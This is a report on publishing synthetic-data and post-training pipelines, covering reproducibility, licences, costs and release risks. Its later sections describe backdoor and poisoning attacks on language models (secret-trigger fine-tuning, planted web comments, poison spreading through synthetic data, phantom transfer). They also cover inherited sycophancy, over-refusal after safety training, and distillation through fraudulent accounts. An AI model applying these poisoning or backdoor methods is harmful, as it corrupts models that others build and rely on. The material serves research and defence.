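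The developers next trained the model briefly on long documents. They then midtrained it on data from three open projects, with 46% from OLMo 3's reasoning data, 42% from a Nemotron post-training set and 12% from OpenThoughts. The model's score on MMLU rose from about 55% after pre-training to 68% after midtraining. Part of that gain may come from a change in the test, since the later version let the model reason before answering. The whole training run cost an estimated €500,000, not including what the three projects spent generating their data.

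Other projects have used smaller parts of NVIDIA's work. Rufus-Air's fine-tuning mixture includes two Nemotron collections, and a third collection supplied 32% of the programming problems used in its reinforcement learning. According to Greco and colleagues, the Allen Institute used NVIDIA's American personas to generate about 220,000 instruction examples for each of OLMo 3's reasoning models. Nemotron-4 340B is still used as a teacher, at least indirectly. The card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning lists it as the generator of some mathematics data and as one of 14 models used to produce a set of chat data.

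These cases show that other developers found the data worth using, but not how much it helped, because none of the papers compares the finished model with one trained without Nemotron data.

### Matching a developer's own post-training

Chang and colleagues complain that most developers describe post-training in too little detail for others to repeat it. They post-trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters, and compared the result with the assistant its developer had built from the same base. Any difference between the two therefore comes from post-training or from how the team tested them.

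| Test | Developer's version | Rufus-Air after SFT | Rufus-Air, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 83.0 | 88.3 | 95.4 |
| IFBench (newer instructions) | 33.6 | 57.8 | 76.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.2 | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.9 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 50.6 | – | 65.6 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 22.7 | – | 37.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 60.3 | – | 53.0 |

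Fine-tuning on public data was enough to beat the developer's version on four of the five tests the team ran at that stage. The final model was ahead on 19 of 20 tests and behind only on creative writing. The margins in mathematics mean little, since repeated runs of the same model on AIME 2025 differed by as much as 4.6 points. The large gains in following instructions are more convincing, although one training stage targeted that skill.

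This is strong evidence that a team without a secret dataset or new human annotation can match a company's post-training. It isn't quite a reproduction, because Amazon's team used a different recipe and started later. GLM-4.5-Air appeared in 2025, while some of the public datasets date from 2026. A stricter test would be whether another team gets similar scores by following the Rufus-Air recipe.

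The paper also reports what failed, which could save other teams some expensive experiments. For the last stage, which trains the assistant to earn high scores from a reward model, the team tried prompts from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. The reward model couldn't reliably score answers to these complex prompts, and the assistant got worse at science and at following instructions. The team settled on a filtered set of simpler prompts from an older Anthropic dataset.

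### Finding the source of a fault

Blank, Ying and colleagues could trace sycophancy in OLMo 3 to its delta-learning pairs because the Allen Institute had published the checkpoints from each stage, the preference data and the names of the teacher models that generated it. Without the names, they could still have traced the sycophancy to those pairs, but they couldn't have tested the two teachers to find out why the pairs caused it.

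Open data also lets people find benchmark questions in datasets that others made. Chang and colleagues compared their 9 million fine-tuning examples with the tests they planned to use. They removed 3,321 examples that overlapped with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, all from a single synthetic dataset. More sensitive searches, followed by manual checks, confirmed 58 examples that repeated competition or science problems, mostly from AIME 2024. Including borderline cases, they removed 4,187 examples in total. The searches could still have missed rewritten questions.

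Secret training data also makes reinforcement learning results hard to interpret, because researchers can't be sure whether a model has learned to solve a problem or has seen the answer before. Ettinger and colleagues note that when a model's earlier training data contains the test, rewards unrelated to correctness can work as well as rewards for correct answers. They therefore released a set of reinforcement learning prompts that they had checked against OLMo 3's pre-training and midtraining data, something outside researchers can't do when only a model's weights are released.

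In its audits for Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA found another inherited fault. Some teacher models occasionally wrote reasoning or answers that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. NVIDIA removed every trajectory that matched certain keywords and patterns, but that may not be enough, since OLMo 3's sycophancy persisted after the most suspicious pairs were removed. Outsiders can at least check for the same tendency in the generators that NVIDIA names.

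### Languages and fields with little data

NVIDIA has published both its personas and the pipeline that makes them. The personas draw on census and other official statistics, and by August 2026 they covered ten regions in 15 language or script editions. The Japanese company NTT DATA used the Japanese personas to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000. Greco and colleagues report that fine-tuning on synthetic data raised the question-answering accuracy of NTT DATA's model from 15.3% to 79.3%. They give only these two scores, so it's hard to tell how much the model learned about law and how much it learned about questions like the original 450.

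The personas have also helped with safety data. A Japanese company, APTO, used them to imitate elderly users in attacks on a model. After safety training, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 6% to 0%, but the test had 100 prompts, so this is a difference of only six answers.

Ciarfaglia and colleagues made Italian reasoning data from English examples that contained written reasoning. They translated the reasoning, put it in the prompt and had Qwen3-32B write a new answer based on it. This preserved the original logic and produced 144 million tokens. The team admits that fine-tuning was probably too short and too focused on reasoning, which left the model weaker at programming and using tools.

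Some fields have plenty of expert work but no matching plain-language requests for it. The security company CrowdStrike had queries its analysts had written in its own query language. It removed sensitive values, used Data Designer to generate a plain-language description of each query, and fine-tuned a Nemotron model on the pairs. The model wrote valid queries 96% of the time but scored only 2.50 out of 5 for meaning, so many of the queries probably didn't do what the user wanted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from Anthropic, scored 94% and 2.35.

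### Licences that follow the data

Nemotron-4's licence let people use the model's output to train other models. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano under a different licence of its own, the Nemotron Open Model License, and some of the model's training data under a separate agreement. With Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA moved to OpenMDW 1.1, which it describes as covering the weights, training data and recipes. With a single licence, users don't have to compare several sets of terms.

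However, NVIDIA can't waive conditions that other companies have set. Qwen and DeepSeek models generated much of the synthetic Nemotron data in EngGPT2. As Ciarfaglia and colleagues explain, anyone who distributes a model trained on that data must meet requirements in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. A developer can therefore have obligations to two Chinese companies without running their models. NVIDIA's page for Nemotron 3 Nano includes the line "Improved using Qwen", presumably to meet a requirement of this kind.

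Different versions of a model can have different licence terms. For their own fine-tuning data, Ciarfaglia and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS because their licences explicitly allow distillation. If a dataset lists its generator only as "Qwen" or "DeepSeek", later users can't check which terms apply.

A dataset can also be more restricted than the model that generated it. Sixteen of the 17 datasets in Rufus-Air have permissive licences. The other is licensed for research only, although the model that generated it is available under Apache 2.0. A company that wanted to use the recipe for a commercial product would have to replace that dataset or get permission to use it.

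The hardest cases involve closed models. OpenAI's ban on using its output to develop competing models restricted Alpaca in 2023, and data from closed models has since entered open collections. One of Rufus-Air's sources has an Apache licence but derives from ShareGPT, which includes many conversations with ChatGPT. The card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning lists Gemini 3 and GPT-5 as the models used for one set of search data. A dataset's licence doesn't prove that its publisher had the right to grant it. It is also unclear whether a company's terms of use bind someone who downloads the data but never agreed to them.

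### Disclosure in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for this summary, which includes a section on synthetic data for naming any generators available on the market. Developers don't have to publish the prompts, the filters or the examples.

These duties also apply to fairly small models. Ciarfaglia and colleagues classify EngGPT2 as a general-purpose model, although its training took only about 5.7 × 10²² calculations. The Act's extra duties for models that could pose systemic risks start at 10²⁵, more than a hundred times as many. A list of generators reveals much less than an open pipeline, but outsiders would at least know which models to test for inherited traits.

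### What a rerun still needs

A complete release doesn't include the computing power to repeat the work. Training OLMo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. Post-training took nine of those days, or roughly $440,000 of the total cost.

Rufus-Air avoided the cost of pre-training, but its fine-tuning still took 512 H200 processors about 13 days. At the price that Ettinger and colleagues used for the older H100s, that would cost about $320,000. Test scores levelled off during the first of three passes through the data, and the team continued from a checkpoint just over halfway through the run, so another team could save nearly half the cost by stopping there. Training agents also brings maintenance costs. Amazon's isolated environments for running the agents' code cost around $10,000 a month.

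A small team is therefore more likely to reuse one part of a pipeline than to run all of it. It can fine-tune a small model on a published dataset, or use a published prompt to generate a few thousand new examples.

A rerun can also fail because a generator has changed or disappeared. GPT-4.1 judged half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, and the SYNTH dataset began with requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are closed models that their owners can update or withdraw, after which the same prompts would produce different data or none. Greco and colleagues consider exact reproduction unrealistic and recommend keeping a record that others can audit, including model versions, settings, prompts, thresholds and rejected examples. Open weights reduce the problem, since anyone can keep a copy of the generator. Publishing the finished data helps even more, because people can still use and inspect the examples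 after the model that wrote them is gone.

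## Risks of publishing pipelines, and the replies

A published dataset can stay in use after the model that generated it is retired, but its publisher can't take it back if someone finds a fault in it or a harmful use for it. To judge whether a release is worth that risk, researchers often consider its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do. For a pipeline, the natural comparison is releasing the model's weights alone, since anyone with the weights can already fine-tune the model on their own data.

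### Misuse

A pipeline generates examples of whatever behavior its instructions describe. Maiya and colleagues used the same method to train a loving assistant and a deliberately malicious one. Someone with bad intentions could reuse a project's generation prompts, filters and judges and change only the description of a good answer.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's existing safety training. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that it compromises the safety of aligned models "even when users do not intend to". Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, deliberately fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant to answer harmful requests that contained a secret phrase and refuse them otherwise. The model's scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, so ordinary testing would have missed the weakness.

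Yet the same experiments suggest that a published pipeline adds little to this risk. Pipelines are valuable because they produce hundreds of thousands of examples, but changing a model's behavior can take far fewer. In the work on Islamic ethics, about one new example per thousand noticeably changed a model's answers. Souly and colleagues found that the success of their fine-tuning depended on the number of harmful examples, and that raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A person can assemble a small dataset without a pipeline, so open weights account for most of the risk.

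A pipeline matters more for goals that need a lot of varied, checked data, such as teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks. Even then, the pipeline needs a teacher model that has the skill or a program that can check whether an attempt succeeded. Someone who already has such a teacher could often use it directly.

Defenders can use the same tools. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how the company, which sells training data and evaluations, made two of NVIDIA's open models safer. It first fine-tuned Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on prompts from its own team of attack specialists. It then generated further tasks and reasoning examples with open-weight models and trained on them with DPO. Scale tested the result on FORTRESS, its own benchmark of 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. Lower scores are better in both columns:

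| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, reasoning before it answers | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 8.0% |
| After SFT | 20.8 | No increase |
| After all stages | 15.3 | 12.5% |

The later stages, which included the synthetic data, made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. With reasoning turned off, training lowered the risk score from 56.4 to 38.1, which was still higher than the original model's score with reasoning on.

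Scale also used reinforcement learning to teach a second model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, to decline requests to profile people by traits such as religion or national origin. The share of these requests it declined rose from 8% to 59%, and it still completed 99.8% of lawful versions of the same tasks. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186.

Scale is a vendor describing its own product, and it built both tests. Its account is still useful evidence that outsiders can strengthen an open model cheaply, although they may be able to weaken one just as cheaply. Scale relied on NVIDIA's weights and open training software but supplied or generated much of the data itself, so the case supports publishing weights and tools more than publishing data.

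### Poisoned data

Poisoning means planting examples in training data to change how a model behaves. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Planted text could enter an alignment pipeline through a seed document, a generator or a public dataset, and then affect every model that developers build with that pipeline.

An attacker may not need much text. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. In every case, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, so a bigger dataset offers little protection by itself. However, writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar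 backdoor. The team didn't test whether backdoors would last through realistic post-training.

Planted text also has to get past collection and filtering. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much would get through if an attacker posted it as public comments on web pages, using a simulation that left real sites unchanged. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and OLMo 3's filters passed 5.5% of the pages that still contained one. Planted text would therefore reach the training data from about 0.13% of pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in OLMo 3's pre-training data.

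Such filters mostly check language and quality, so fluent poisoned text can pass them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three published collections of poisoned examples through several filtering pipelines and compared them with clean versions of the same material. The shares of poisoned and clean text that passed never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. One quality classifier accepted 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a project meant to corrupt AI training data, but only 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

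Having a model rewrite the data removes some kinds of poison but not others. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase poisoned pages, as some developers do to improve web text. Random character strings survived in about 1% of the pages, while plain statements that one company was better than a competitor survived in 65%, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

Post-training reduced the effect of such statements. When they made up 0.1% of the pre-training tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter base model chose the favoured company 19 points more often than a clean model did. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the difference to 2.6 points. In a 65-million-parameter model, the difference fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. This suggests that larger models lose more of the bias, although even the largest of these models was small by current standards.

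The generator in a synthetic pipeline may be poisoned. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, trained Llama 3 models on data that was 2% poisoned and used them to answer ordinary prompts. Under standard attacks, the planted content appeared in at most about 1% of the answers, and usually in far fewer. The researchers attribute this to the prompts. Among 4.3 million prompts from public datasets, fewer than one in 400 concerned the poisoned subjects, so the prompts rarely elicited the planted content.

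They then designed an attack to spread through synthetic data. In 13 of 15 backdoor tests, over half of the generated answers contained the planted text. A check for abrupt changes in the predictability of the wording caught 87% of the poisoned training examples in a crude version of the attack, but only about 30% in a better disguised one. Synthetic data therefore protects well against attacks that weren't designed to spread through it, but not against this one.

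An attacker can also spread poison across a dataset so that no single example contains it. *Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), adapts subliminal learning to ordinary text. Most subliminal learning requires a teacher and student with the same base model, but this attack worked whichever models wrote the data and trained on it. It survived 11 defences that checked or changed the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. The researchers recommend filtering the data, examining models internally and auditing them after training.

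All these attacks can affect closed pipelines too, and a poisoned generator can spread its fault even if its developer releases only the weights. Publishing the pipeline can spread an attack further, because other developers train directly on the data, as Engineering Group and Amazon did with Nemotron's. It also lets attackers see which sources and filters a project uses.

Graf and colleagues tested how useful that information would be. They had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using results from OLMo 3's published filters. The comments' survival rate didn't rise significantly, probably because the filters work on whole pages and a short comment has little effect. This is one experiment with one set of filters, and the researchers leave open whether attackers could exploit the information in other ways. Published prompts could also help an attacker predict which subjects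 a generator will be asked about, and so weaken the protection that Liang and colleagues observed.

The best argument for publishing is that attackers must commit to their poisoned examples before defenders inspect the dataset and the trained model, as Souly and colleagues point out in defending their own publication. When the data is public, many more people can do that inspection. This advantage is smaller against phantom transfer, since reading the examples doesn't reveal the poison.

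### Shared failures and leaked tests

Developers who use the same pipeline inherit its gaps. Suppose its topic list omits medicines for children, and its judge scores confident answers above cautious ones. Every model trained on the output may then answer questions about children's doses badly, even if the developers started from different base models.

Shared gaps make it less useful to check one model with another. If two models each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 1% of errors will get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 10% will get past both, and the second check adds nothing. Real cases presumably fall between these extremes.

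Evidence for this risk is mostly indirect. Tülu 3 became about as sycophantic as OLMo 3 after training on OLMo 3's preference data, so two models can acquire the same flaw from one dataset. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that the generating prompts and the generator model affect which traits pass to a student. A developer who reuses published prompts with a different generator may therefore still inherit some of the original faults. Neither study measures how often models built with one pipeline fail on the same real requests.

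Public prompts can also make tests less reliable. If a test writer reuses a published pipeline, the questions may closely resemble the pipeline's training data, which would favour models trained on that data. Test questions can also leak into public training data, as Chang and colleagues found when they checked their fine-tuning examples.

Keeping pipelines private wouldn't solve either problem. Developers who do so still train on output from the same few generators, and outsiders can't search private data for benchmark questions. Publishing a pipeline does make it more tempting to copy. Developers with only a model's weights would have to write their own topics, prompts and filters, and would probably make somewhat different mistakes. Those who reuse a pipeline can recover some of that variety by changing its seeds and judges.

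### The distillation disputes of 2026

Synthetic data also spreads capability, since a student model can acquire skills that its teacher's developer spent heavily to create. In 2026, this led to a dispute between American and Chinese companies, and then between their governments. The dispute concerned closed models more than published pipelines.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect output from Claude, which it doesn't sell in China:

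| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading with rubrics, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Many of these requests match the stages of an alignment pipeline. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers as a reward model would, and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account records and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but outsiders can't check those records.

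In the same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' output, according to Just Security. In August, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) described a larger accusation against Alibaba, involving 28.8 million exchanges. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had reportedly forbidden its researchers to distil competitors' models, and smaller Chinese companies have since overtaken it. Distillation may have helped them, but so may many other differences between the companies.

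Anthropic also argued that the practice is dangerous because distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. This is plausible, since data collected for coding or reasoning would contain few refusals, but Anthropic published no measurements. The company has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, and has long supported export controls on advanced chips.

The American government largely adopted these accusations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that Chinese firms could face sanctions. In September, three security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued an advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use,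 share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could also mislead legitimate customers flagged by mistake.

The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. This is hard to reconcile with the model's release in September 2025, well after the original R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't explain this.

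China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. In Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a ministry spokesperson describes distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatens to respond to any American action.

In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. The story, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes distillation spreading from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies'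 breakthroughs. In government documents, officials encouraged distillation but didn't tell companies to use American models.

In the same story, an American official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms and data. Neither side offered figures that would settle the question.

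Restrictions may have moved distillation to other models instead of ending it. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to those models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* describes a wider shift to Gemini, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter.

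In much of the argument, distillation is confused with the way a developer gets access to the teacher model. Anthropic, the NSA, CISA and the FBI all call distillation itself legitimate. They object to false accounts, evasion of regional limits and breaches of terms of use. Generating data with Nemotron involves none of these, because its licence allows that use. The agencies' advisory nonetheless lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI publishes its weights under a licence that permits distillation.

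The two kinds of distillation can also form a chain. NVIDIA generated much of Nemotron 3 Ultra's data with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Z.AI and MiniMax, three companies that the advisory accuses. If the accusations are correct, some of Claude's abilities may have passed through Chinese models into an American one, and NVIDIA would still have complied with the models' licences.

A published pipeline adds little to unauthorised extraction, because the hard part is getting access to a strong closed model. Published data can add more, because it contains the teacher's answers, which anyone can use without an account. If the teacher is an open model, anyone with its weights could have generated similar answers, so the release mainly saves time and computing power. A public dataset that includes a closed model's output, such as the search data from Gemini 3 and GPT-5 that NVIDIA lists for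 Nemotron 3.5, makes available material that open weights alone would not.

### Options between open and closed

Developers can stage a release by publishing the method first and the data later, or by requiring users to apply for access, as NVIDIA does for part of the Nemotron 3.5 data. This leaves time to find poisoned examples, private information or benchmark questions before copies spread. NVIDIA's arrangement shows that access controls are practical for a large dataset, but not that they prevent misuse. Access controls can also delay outside researchers who might find faults.

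Developers can also withhold the riskiest parts. Souly and colleagues published their results but not the code or data that might help an attacker. Withholding works best for material that others would struggle to recreate and for test questions, which lose their value once models train on them, but less well for small sets of harmful examples that others can easily make. The evidence for hiding filters is weak, because GPT-4.1 gained little from seeing their results.

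Provenance records have stronger support. They state which model, prompt and filter produced each example. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, showed how such records could help find hidden bias. They converted a biased dataset's answers to embeddings, subtracted those of clean answers to the same prompts, and averaged the differences. They then looked for topics close to the result. The table shows how often a topic related to the hidden bias appeared among the 20 closest, and how often one related to a bias the dataset didn't have appeared there:

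| Source of the clean answers | Correct detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| An unbiased version of the model that wrote the data | 97% | 7% |
| Other models, because the generator is unknown | 57% | 11% |

Using the same model for the comparison cancels out its ordinary style, leaving mostly the bias. Some entries in NVIDIA's model card list the generator as "Undisclosed", which prevents this comparison. Jürß and Liò tested only datasets in which every example carried the same bias, so a partly poisoned dataset would be harder to diagnose. The method also identifies a general subject, such as religion, more reliably than the exact target.

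*Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers deliberately added a very small number of harmless poisoned examples to its pre-training data and published them all. Researchers can use the model to study whether planted behaviour lasts through realistic post-training, a question that Souly and colleagues left open. Auditors can also test their methods by comparing what they find with what the developers planted.
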